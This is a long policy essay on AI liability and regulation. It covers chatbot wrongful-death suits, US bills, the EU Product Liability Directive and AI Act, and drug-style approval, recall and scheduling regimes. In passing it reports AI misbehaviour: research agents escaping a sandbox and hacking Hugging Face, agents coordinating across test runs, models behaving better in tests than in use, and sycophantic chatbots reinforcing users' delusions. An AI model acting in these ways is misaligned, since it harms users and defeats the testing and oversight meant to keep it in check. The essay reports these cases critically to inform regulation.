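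Epstein Becker Green writes that the jury applied "product liability logic". That is only loosely true, because the jury found negligence. In 2023 the court handling these California cases had ruled that social media platforms are not products under product liability law, although it let the negligence claims continue. The verdict is good evidence that jurors will blame a company for a harmful design, but weak evidence about what happens when plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness.

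Other courts have disagreed on the same point. Another California court said in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product, but did not decide whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. Later that year, a federal court in California ruled that some platform features resembled tangible property closely enough for product claims to proceed.

The largest group of chatbot cases is also in California. In February 2026 the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) order coordinated separate suits against OpenAI. McWaters and Stubblefield see the title as a sign that courts are accepting product claims, but the title has no legal effect. According to the National Law Review, the twelve cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. The claimants say that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without properly testing its "sycophantic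 design", meaning its tendency to agree with users and flatter them.

One of the twelve, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns the suicide of teenager Adam Raine. His parents pleaded strict liability and negligence over both ChatGPT's design and its warnings, so the negligence claims could survive a ruling that ChatGPT isn't a product. OpenAI replied that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT was to blame, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). When Mondaq surveyed the litigation in early 2026, the court had not ruled on duty, defect or causation.

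Another suit, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, raises the question of which version of a product a court should examine. Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, had started using ChatGPT for help with homework. His family allege that it harmed him after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model, according to McGuireWoods (2025). If they are right, the court should examine the upgraded version rather than the one he first signed up for.

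The number of cases is still growing. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants, filed three more in October. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. In a case over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. None of these cases has yet produced a verdict on whether a chatbot is defective.

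### Is AI a service or speech?

Companies that call AI a service can point out that American courts long treated software disputes as contract matters, governed by terms that users had to accept. Service cases are also easier to defend, since a company can win by showing that it behaved reasonably.

Claimants respond by focusing on what a particular feature does. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, find that courts increasingly compare software features with things that product law already covers, such as warnings, default settings and safety mechanisms. A missing age check can then count as a missing safeguard, however the app as a whole is classified. Ulmer and colleagues add that this approach burdens even companies that eventually win, because they may first have to hand over internal documents about design and testing.

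Looking at features is a sensible way to avoid the service argument. An agent running on its developer's servers looks even more like a service than an app does, since customers never receive a copy. But the developer can inspect, change or stop the agent at any time, which is a reason to expect more of the developer than of a toaster maker whose product has left the factory.

The speech argument is more dangerous for claimants because it could also defeat negligence claims. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, warns that a final ruling against First Amendment protection would deter the development of generative AI. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers answered that their case was about a defective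 product with foreseeable harms.

This reply works well for age checks and reporting tools, which involve no expression. It works less well for sycophancy, because a claimant has to point to what the chatbot wrote to prove that it flatters people, and the company has to change what it writes to fix the defect. An appeal court could therefore accept the distinction between design and content and still reject many of the OpenAI claims.

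Claimants have a better answer to the speech defence when the AI system is an agent. A model produces text to make a program transfer money or attack a server, but the transfer or attack harms the victim even if they never read the text. The speech defence would still matter for an agent that publishes articles or writes to people.

### Bills in New Jersey and Congress

A legislature can end the argument over classification by declaring AI a product. New Jersey's bill A5607 would do this for chatbots, including those for customer service and office work. It follows a model bill from three advocacy groups. Giella reports that one committee approved it on 19 October 2026 and that it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November. It would still need approval from both chambers and the governor.

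A5607 would give providers a duty to prevent their chatbots from injuring users. As Giella describes it, the duty goes further than ordinary strict liability, because injury seems to be enough without separate proof of a defect. Users could sue for their losses and legal costs, and violations of the bill's specific requirements could cost $5,000 each. But the duty covers only users, and an agent can also injure people who have never used it.

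The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is closer to traditional product law and would cover all AI systems. It counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of a system's design, so a developer could not avoid liability by saying it never intended them. Someone suing over careless design would have to identify a reasonable alternative design, unless the original was manifestly unreasonable. A developer would also be strictly liable for a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Courts could infer a defect from the kind of accident, even if nobody could find the specific flaw.

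Several of its rules suit agents. Claimants could recover financial losses, and contracts could not waive their rights. A deployer that substantially modified a system without the developer's authorisation would be liable as a developer. The deployer would also be liable for the developer's failings if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

The bill's weakness is that it judges defects at the time of "sale or distribution" but does not specify when a developer distributes an agent that stays on the developer's servers and changes every few weeks. The rule could work well if each update counts as a new distribution, but it would miss much of the danger if only the first sale counts.

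PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page says the Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and in late August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it as introduced. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says the bill would apply to harm that occurred before enactment, which may be unfair to companies that could not have known the rules.

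The disclosures of hacking by AI agents led to newer proposals. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley called agents "a product". But the bill he had announced the day before would make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would help claimants less than the product template normally does. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also pointed out that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

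### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than Congress. It adopted product liability rules in 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* page notes. The new Directive, 2024/2853, covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by then. It expressly includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it online, so a company can't avoid the rules by calling its AI a service. The Directive doesn't cover pure information, such as the content of an e-book.

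Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is close to the American consumer-expectation test, but the Directive lists factors for courts to consider, including the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

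The Directive also changes the moment at which courts judge a product. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new rules remove that defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product remains within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it to others, is liable as a manufacturer.

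Evidence is also hard to get, because the developer holds most of the records of how an AI system works. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

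The Directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. It doesn't cover businesses' losses or money that an agent wastes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money. Its example is JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent.

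A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to bring, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the agent incidents have revived the debate, including over harm during testing. The centrist parties that support the Commission president disagree about reviving the rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that one Green member of the European Parliament argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

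### Which assumptions hold for agents

Product law assumes that harm begins with a defective product. That assumption fits best when the developer's training or missing safeguards caused the harm. The law can also cover an agent's own harmful choices if courts treat unexpected behaviour as part of the design, as the AI LEAD Act would. It also covers a deployer that rebuilds the agent, but it less clearly covers one that only gives the agent a password that allows dangerous access. The assumption fits worst when several agents, each safe enough alone, cause harm together. The Directive lets courts consider how a product foreseeably interacts with others, but a claimant must still show that at least one of the products was defective.

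The assumption that a product's danger is fixed at sale is false for almost every agent. The EU's rule about continuing control works well for agents that stay on a developer's servers, because the developer stays responsible for as long as it can fix the defect. The rule helps less with open-weight models, because a developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

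Some agents cause harm before any sale, as OpenAI's research model did at Hugging Face. The Directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service. Hugging Face could not claim under it anyway, because only individuals can. An American company in the same position would probably have to prove negligence, using the developer's records of what its staff saw and when.

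## Approval before sale and recall afterwards

People receive compensation only after something has hurt them. Governments can act earlier by requiring pre-market approval, which means nobody may sell something until a regulator or assessor has judged evidence of its safety. If it later proves dangerous, a recall takes it out of use until someone fixes it. EU product law and drug law both use these tools, but they differ in who judges the evidence and how much a company must produce.

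### EU product law and the AI Act

Most goods go on sale in the EU without any official examining them. The maker of a toaster, for example, first states the product's intended purpose, which determines which laws apply. Those laws set broad requirements, such as protection against electric shock, and technical standards turn them into criteria an engineer can measure. The maker then carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product meets the requirements. A toaster's maker can do this itself, but a pacemaker's maker needs an independent assessor, called a notified body. The maker then attaches the CE mark and watches for problems once the product is in use.

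The EU's AI Act applies this pattern to software. It sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains. The Act bans the uses in the top level, such as social scoring, and sets no rules for most uses in the bottom level. It requires conformity assessment for high-risk uses, which include ranking job applicants, scoring exams and controlling safety in critical infrastructure.

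Before a company can sell an agent that ranks job applicants, the EU's AI Act requires it to show, among other things, that it has managed the agent's risks and that the agent keeps logs, allows human oversight and resists attack. The company can assess all this itself, because the Act requires a notified body (an independent assessor) mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need one. For most high-risk uses, then, the EU relies on the company's own assessment before sale, backed by paperwork and the threat of penalties.

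A "substantial modification" after release requires a fresh assessment. The Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An update that lets the agent reject applicants without a person's approval would probably count, but one that only makes its emails more polite probably would not.

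Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the standards were not ready. Amendments that took effect on 27 July delayed them by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

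| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including one on "nudification" apps |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety laws |

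The delay may not be long enough. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on how a provider should manage quality internally. A company that follows a published standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a published standard, it has to work out for itself how much logging or human oversight is enough.

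The amendments also changed which rules apply to robots. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that legislators moved machinery to a "sectoral approach", so an AI system in a factory machine falls mainly under machinery law.

Britain is less able to use this pattern for agents. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers wide powers to write product-safety rules, but it defines a product as a tangible item. Ministers could use it to regulate a robot vacuum cleaner, probably including its software, but not an agent that customers reach through a website.

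### Agents assembled from several companies' parts

The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that both apply when one company builds an agent on another's model. The model developer's duties depend on how general and powerful the model is. The company that sells the agent under its own name is the provider of the system, and its duties depend mostly on what the agent is used for.

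This works reasonably well for the recruitment agent. Its seller is responsible for the whole system, even if the model, the memory software and the email tool come from three other companies. The seller may struggle to get the information it needs from those suppliers, but the Act at least makes clear that the seller has to ask for it.

The gap is larger for coding agents. Nannini and colleagues list the laws that apply to nine kinds of agent. Agents that write, test and deploy software face transparency rules and sometimes the EU's cybersecurity rules for digital products, but they do not count as high-risk merely because they can change a live system. A company could therefore connect a model to a code repository, a cloud account and administrator passwords without a conformity assessment of the combination. Nobody would have to describe the purpose of the combined system, even if each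 supplier had described the purpose of its own part.

The Act's definition of intended purpose makes this worse, because it relies on what the provider writes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider markets an agent for "office work" and a customer uses it to rank job applicants, the customer has changed the purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties. The rule is reasonable for a deliberate change, but a manager who types a new request may not realise that it has made the company a regulated provider.

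Substantial modification is equally hard to identify, because an agent's saved notes can alter its behaviour without any action by an engineer. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace such changes. They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. They also want software outside the model to limit the agent's permissions, so that a forbidden payment fails whatever text the model produces. Both measures are useful, but OpenAI's July agents found routes that no inventory would have listed.

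The Act would probably not have covered those agents anyway. It exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not include testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated.

### How drug approval works

A drug company tests a new molecule on animals, then usually on a small number of healthy people to look for toxic effects, and then on larger groups of patients to learn whether it works and what harm it does. It sends the results to a regulator, such as the FDA in the United States, which decides whether the drug is safe and effective enough to be sold for a particular use. The regulator can later demand more studies, change the label or remove the drug from sale.

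Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the essential feature of this system is that it combines compulsory experiments with a veto. Many laws require a test or a form before sale, but the veto gives the regulator power over how companies test, because a badly designed trial may not lead to approval. Companies also test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than they would need to satisfy themselves.

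A company with other drugs in development has a further reason to behave well, because its future profits depend on the same regulator. This incentive could also work for AI developers, which depend on a stream of new products too, but the approval process would be too slow for them. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with a stronger version about two months later, so by the end of a six-month review, Astra would already have been out of date.

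### Where drug approval fits AI badly

Carpenter's essay was a preliminary draft that he developed later that year with Carson Ezell for AIES, an academic conference on AI ethics. Both papers start with the conditions that make drug approval possible and then discuss whether the most advanced AI meets them.

A drug regulator knows what it is approving because the molecule stays the same, but an AI model changes with fine-tuning or with the software around it. If every altered version needs approval, inspectors have far more products to review and miss more dangers because they have less time for each. If only major new models need approval, a dangerous variant may escape review. Such changes also make evidence harder to combine. A regulator can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, whereas a report about one company's agent may reveal little about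 another company's agent built on the same model.

The drug regulator also knows roughly what to look for. Carpenter illustrates this with a simple formula from insurance:

total harm in a period = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N

Here N is the number of harmful events, and each Y is the cost of one event. Under the usual assumptions, the expected total is the average number of events multiplied by their average cost. If a drug is likely to cause 20 cases of liver damage a year at an average cost of $500,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year. Trials and decades of medical research supply estimates of both numbers. With advanced AI, the regulator may not have a complete list of events to count. Past costs can also mislead the regulator into believing that the worst accident so far is the worst possible, a mistake that Carpenter, borrowing from the writer Nassim Taleb, calls the "Lucretius problem".

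Testing has improved since 2024. AISI's cyber ranges and simulated attacks on software suppliers are early equivalents of drug safety measures such as counting cases of liver damage. But they cover only a few dangers that people had already thought of, and a regulator would need to judge a general-purpose agent on many more.

Drug regulators also get help that AI regulators lack. Doctors control who takes a medicine, and insurers often refuse to pay for an unapproved one. In banking, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, according to *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). AI has no comparable body of inspectors, and a developer can train a model without announcing it. Laboratories could also leave a country with strict rules, and their models would still reach its citizens.

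Regulators have trouble enforcing the terms of drug approval even under good conditions. Carpenter cites a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. Another study found that more than seven in ten such commitments for drugs approved between 2013 and 2016 were late by the end of 2020. A law that lets an AI agent onto the market early in return for later studies would need a stronger penalty for not finishing them.

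### What regulators could adapt

Carpenter and Ezell think these problems could be overcome. Training the largest models takes huge amounts of computing power, so the companies that supply it could help a regulator detect unreported projects. Regulators could also agree on standard tests, some of which might resemble the stress tests used to check whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Carpenter and Ezell warn that stress tests cover only disasters someone has imagined. Tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

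Carpenter would partly answer this with what he calls "speculative pathology". Experts, perhaps with AI's help, would describe harms that have not happened yet, such as a model taking over a power grid, and try to estimate their costs. He adds that one frightening story should not be enough to justify the strictest possible rule.

The later paper also widens the definition of approval. Carpenter's draft concerned tests before marketing, while Carpenter and Ezell's definition lets a regulator block any later stage of development. An abandoned drug on a laboratory shelf threatens few people, but someone can steal an abandoned model's weights and run them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run or for operating a large data centre. Requiring approval at these stages would be much more likely to cover OpenAI's July agents than a rule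 about sales.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learning from the results. American drug law developed in a similar way. The 1906 law let the government inspect and remove drugs already on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that with a gradual approach, the worst harm could happen while regulators are still learning and be hard to reverse.

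The AI Now Institute argues that regulators should borrow from the FDA by judging an AI system's benefits along with its risks, since nobody can decide whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of what the system achieves. This argument does not depend on predicting every danger, and it is especially relevant to agents. A company might accept some danger from an agent that finds serious security flaws overnight, but not from one that slightly speeds up expense claims.

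AI Now also values the information that approval produces. Before the FDA existed, outsiders knew little about how drugs worked. The agency made companies do research and keep records, and now publishes some of what they submit, along with its own analysis. Similar records for AI would help independent auditors, and injured people could use them in court even if the regulator had wrongly approved the system.

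This is a good answer to people who dismiss approval because no test is perfect, but it does not answer Carpenter's main objections. AI Now accepts that developers of general-purpose systems rarely make specific claims that a regulator could test. It also notes that AI has no close equivalent of the doctor, and that employers, banks and police forces often use AI on people who did not choose it. If those people are harmed, they may not know which system was used, whereas a patient who suffers a side effect knows which drug they took.

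### A proposal for AI companions

Approval is easier to design for a narrower product. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, proposes it for AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. Companies would have to show before launch that a companion has working safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships.

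American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein would classify it by its effect on health instead. Under her test, a company could no longer avoid review by calling its chatbot entertainment while teenagers rely on it for emotional support. One survey she cites found that 33 per cent of teenagers had used AI companions for personal interactions such as friendship or emotional support.

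Many AI companions are already on sale, so Bernstein considers recall more urgent than approval. She argues that bills banning companions for minors amount to recalls, because a company could redesign its product and bring it back. No American agency can recall these chatbots, so she wants Congress to create one that can or give the power to an existing agency. Companies would have to report harm and changes in use, such as how many hours people spend with a companion. She thinks this would cost them little because they already collect such data.

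She answers critics who say companies could move abroad by arguing that Apple and Google could remove unapproved apps from their American stores. To those who consider approval too restrictive, she points out that although the FDA initially turns back more than a third of drug applications, most companies that correct the problems and reapply succeed.

Calling a ban on AI companions for minors a recall is more persuasive if someone has the power to lift it, but a law that simply bars minors from using companions does not create an agency to test a redesigned one. Some of Bernstein's conditions for approval are also much harder to verify than others. An assessor can check in a few weeks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm in test conversations. Showing that it does not weaken children's social skills could take years, and Bernstein expects some effects to stay hidden that long. A regulator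 would therefore either keep companions away from children for years or approve them on weak evidence.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have already dealt with software that changes after approval. Normally, a medical device maker must return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Repeated applications would be slow for AI devices that improve with new data, so in December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance.

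The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on these plans for AI devices, the plan should describe the intended changes, set out the method for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The method should specify the data, the retraining procedure, the results that the new version must achieve and how the update will reach users.

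Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner if the updated software finds at least as many strokes as before in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms. If an update passes, the company can release it without another application. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. To make the software look for tumours as well, the company must go back to the FDA, because the plan covers only the approved use.

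The AI Act allows something similar, since a change planned for in the initial conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. A developer could use such a plan for an agent that runs on its own servers. It could promise to repeat certain tests on each version, withhold any version that does worse, and seek a new review before letting the agent make payments. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that retesting can stop a bad update. That decision was voluntary, however, whereas a device maker breaks the law if it departs from its plan without permission.

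Advance plans work for stroke software because its use is narrow and a fixed test measures most of what matters. They would help less with an agent that accepts any office task, because the developer cannot describe abilities it does not expect and does not control the tools and passwords deployers add. The plan would therefore have to limit the permissions deployers may grant, and the agent's software would have to enforce those limits.

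### Recalling software that acts

Recalls used to depend on owners returning a product or taking it to a garage. Bernstein describes "over-the-air" recalls, in which a carmaker repairs vehicles by sending them new software while the US road-safety regulator checks that the carmaker complies. Companies start most recalls voluntarily, but she argues they do so because the regulator could force them to.

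Waymo's driverless taxis show how software that acts in the physical world can be restricted or recalled after release. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said there had been no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its taxis kept running on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one before it had a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

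Waymo could respond this way because it operates the cars and can change where they drive. It did not have to find every owner, and it could stop freeway rides while keeping the rest of a service that provides more than half a million rides a week. A developer could similarly disable a hosted agent's access to payments while leaving its calendar functions on. The lack of a fix would then matter less, because the restriction would protect people while engineers worked on one.

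The case also shows why recalls are necessary even with a good safety record. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. That average is strong evidence for allowing the service, but it gives little indication of how the cars will behave at an unusual road closure.

Remote recalls can themselves cause harm. Bernstein notes that some adults in intimate relationships with AI companions became very distressed when an update changed the companion's personality. Abruptly disabling a hospital's scheduling agent could also cause harm if the staff no longer know how to do the work without it.

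Recall is of little use once people have downloaded a model's weights. The AI Act defines a recall as a measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot do any of these to a copy on someone else's computer. It can make what the Act calls a withdrawal, but that only stops further supply.

An effective check before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models. Yet the Act exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models still have duties under a separate part of the Act, even if the weights are open. They must evaluate serious risks, but they do not need a regulator's approval before release, as drug makers do.

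### What a test at one moment can establish

One successful attack proves that an agent can carry it out under the test conditions. A clean result is much harder to interpret, for the same statistical reason that made a developer's testing before sale so slow. After 300 independent tasks without harm, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of harm is below about 1 per cent. Customers who run 10,000 such tasks a day could still see up to 100 harmful acts. Lowering that limit to one a day would take about 30,000 clean tests.

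The assumptions behind this calculation can also fail for agents. OpenAI's July agents shared messages, so their test runs were not independent. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might teach a model to behave better in tests than in real use. Even an accurate result applies only to the version, instructions, tools and permissions that the assessor examined.

An assessor can get longer-lasting results by testing the controls around the model. It can check whether separate software blocks a payment above the limit, whether the logs record every action and how quickly the developer can shut down every running copy. These controls can fail too, as OpenAI's sandbox did, but the assessor can test them without predicting every task that customers will give the agent. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove all such controls, so the assessor has to judge what that model could do for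 someone who has removed its safeguards and is willing to spend money on making it more capable.

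## Drug scheduling: ranking danger and controlling access

Pre-market approval determines whether a company may sell a medicine. In American law, a second system controls who may make, hold and supply medicines that people might misuse and drugs that no doctor prescribes. Congress created it in the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into five classes called schedules. Almost every duty and penalty in the Act depends on a drug's schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025).

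Nobody seems to have published a developed proposal for scheduling AI as drugs are scheduled, but parts of the idea are already in use or proposed. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, one for everybody and one for organisations it approves. Some legislators also want to restrict chatbots that encourage dependence. Governments have used drug law to impose both kinds of restriction for more than fifty years, often with bad results.

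### How a drug gets a schedule

Congress can schedule a drug by passing a law, and it needs no scientific findings to do so. Otherwise the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, does it by regulation. The DEA must first ask the Department of Health and Human Services for a scientific and medical evaluation, which the FDA prepares. Both agencies consider eight factors, which Gillespie and Oliva, in *Institutional Design, Drug Policy, and the Limits of Abstraction*, set out:

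1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
2. scientific evidence of its effects on the body
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it
4. its history and current pattern of abuse
5. the scope, duration and significance of that abuse
6. the risk to public health
7. its tendency to cause psychological or physical dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on a schedule

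If the health department recommends against control, the DEA may not schedule the drug. Otherwise the DEA must make findings on the drug's potential for abuse, whether it has a "currently accepted medical use" in the United States, and either its safety under medical supervision or the dependence it causes. The DEA then publishes a proposal, takes comments and offers a hearing. Opponents can challenge the final decision in court.

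| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | No | No accepted safety, even under supervision | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes | May cause severe dependence | OxyContin |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Buprenorphine |
| IV | Lower than III | Yes | Less dependence than III | Valium |
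| V | Lower than IV | Yes | Less dependence than IV | Some codeine cough medicines |

A drug's schedule does not measure how much harm the drug does. Cocaine is in Schedule II because it has an accepted medical use, and Congress exempted alcohol and tobacco from scheduling without explanation. *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design* (Lawrence and Pozen, 2026) cites estimates of more than 480,000 American deaths a year from smoking and about 178,000 from excessive drinking. By comparison, opioid overdoses killed nearly 80,000 people in 2023.

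### From the factory to the patient

The Act aims to create a closed system, in which a registered person or company is responsible for a drug at every step until it reaches the patient, who doesn't have to register. For example, the DEA sets a national production quota each year for oxycodone, the painkiller in OxyContin, and gives each manufacturer a share. The manufacturer must register annually, keep its stock in a safe or vault, and record what it makes and sells. A distributor needs a written order to buy the drug, and a copy goes to the DEA. The distributor must also report suspicious orders from pharmacies, such as unusually large or frequent ones. The pharmacy must take an inventory every two years and needs a new prescription each time it supplies a patient, because the Act forbids refills for Schedule II drugs like oxycodone.

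The DEA can inspect any of these businesses, but it has much less control over doctors. Lawrence and Pozen describe a doctor's registration as almost a formality, since the DEA must accept most applicants who hold a state medical licence. Once doctors are registered, the Act leaves nearly all prescribing decisions to them.

A registered company that breaks the rules on records or storage usually faces civil penalties, but serious violations can bring fines and short prison terms. People who make, sell or possess drugs outside the system commit crimes, and traffickers can receive long sentences. American police made more than 1.5 million drug arrests in 2019, most under state laws that resemble the federal one.

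Quotas work only if officials can estimate how much of a drug the country legitimately needs. The DEA failed to answer manufacturers' quota applications on time every year from 2001 to 2014, according to *Controlled Substances* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Wosinska proposes transferring the job to the FDA in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*.

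### New drugs that are on no list

A chemist can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result before the DEA has scheduled it. Ordinary scheduling takes years, so in 1984 Congress added an emergency procedure. The DEA can place a drug in Schedule I after 30 days' notice if it considers this necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. It has to examine only the history and scale of the drug's abuse and the risk to public health. The order lasts two years, or three if permanent scheduling is under way, and the Act bars courts from reviewing it.

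The Analogue Act of 1986 covers some unlisted drugs. An analogue is an unapproved substance that resembles a Schedule I or II drug. One test is whether its chemical structure is similar. Another is whether its effect on the nervous system is similar or stronger, or whether the seller intends it to be. The Congressional Research Service presents these tests as alternatives, but most courts require similarity in both structure and effect. The law treats an analogue as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it.

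The Act also controls ingredients. Ephedrine has ordinary medical uses, but people can make methamphetamine from it, so sellers must record and report transactions and limit how much each customer buys. Similar but looser rules cover common solvents such as acetone.

In 2018 the DEA used its emergency power to place temporary controls on the whole family of substances related to fentanyl. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026), this family could include 24 million chemicals, far too many for the agencies to evaluate one at a time. Congress kept extending the controls until it made them permanent in July 2025.

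A substance can resemble a dangerous drug in structure without sharing its effects. In 1985 the DEA temporarily scheduled two relatives of fentanyl, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl. The orders expired the next year, and the DEA later concluded that both substances were "essentially inactive".

### How the schedules failed on opioids

Lawrence and Pozen think mood-altering drugs have features that make them hard to control under any system. The prohibition problem is that people with an addiction tend to keep buying when a ban raises the price or the risk, while dealers switch to stronger drugs because small packages are easier to smuggle. The pharma problem is that companies selling something habit-forming have an unusually strong incentive to create demand for it. The pluralism problem is that experts can estimate some of a drug's risks but cannot settle political disagreements about how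 much its benefits are worth.

The opioid crisis began inside the closed system, with drugs that registered companies made and licensed doctors prescribed. In the 1990s Purdue Pharma promoted OxyContin with starter coupons, gifts and free conferences for doctors. Opioid prescribing in the United States rose fourfold between 1999 and 2010, and overdose deaths involving prescription opioids rose about as fast. When authorities restricted prescriptions, many users moved to heroin and later to fentanyl. Opioid deaths increased from just over 20,000 a year in the late 2000s to nearly 50,000 in 2017 and nearly 80,000 in 2023.

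This sequence doesn't prove that the restrictions caused the later deaths. Gillespie and Oliva object that the crisis always had several overlapping causes, and that blaming it mainly on drug companies leaves most of them out. Bans can also succeed. The DEA largely eliminated the sedative methaqualone (Quaaludes) after it became a club drug in the 1970s. Lawrence and Pozen attribute this partly to the small market and partly to the availability of safer sedatives.

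They would keep the schedules but take scheduling decisions away from the DEA, restrict lobbying and advertising by manufacturers, and create new schedules for regulated non-medical use. Gillespie and Oliva are reluctant to add schedules while the scheduling criteria make so little sense. They want health agencies to have more say, and they point out that the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission already have powers over drug marketing.

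### Dependence on companion chatbots

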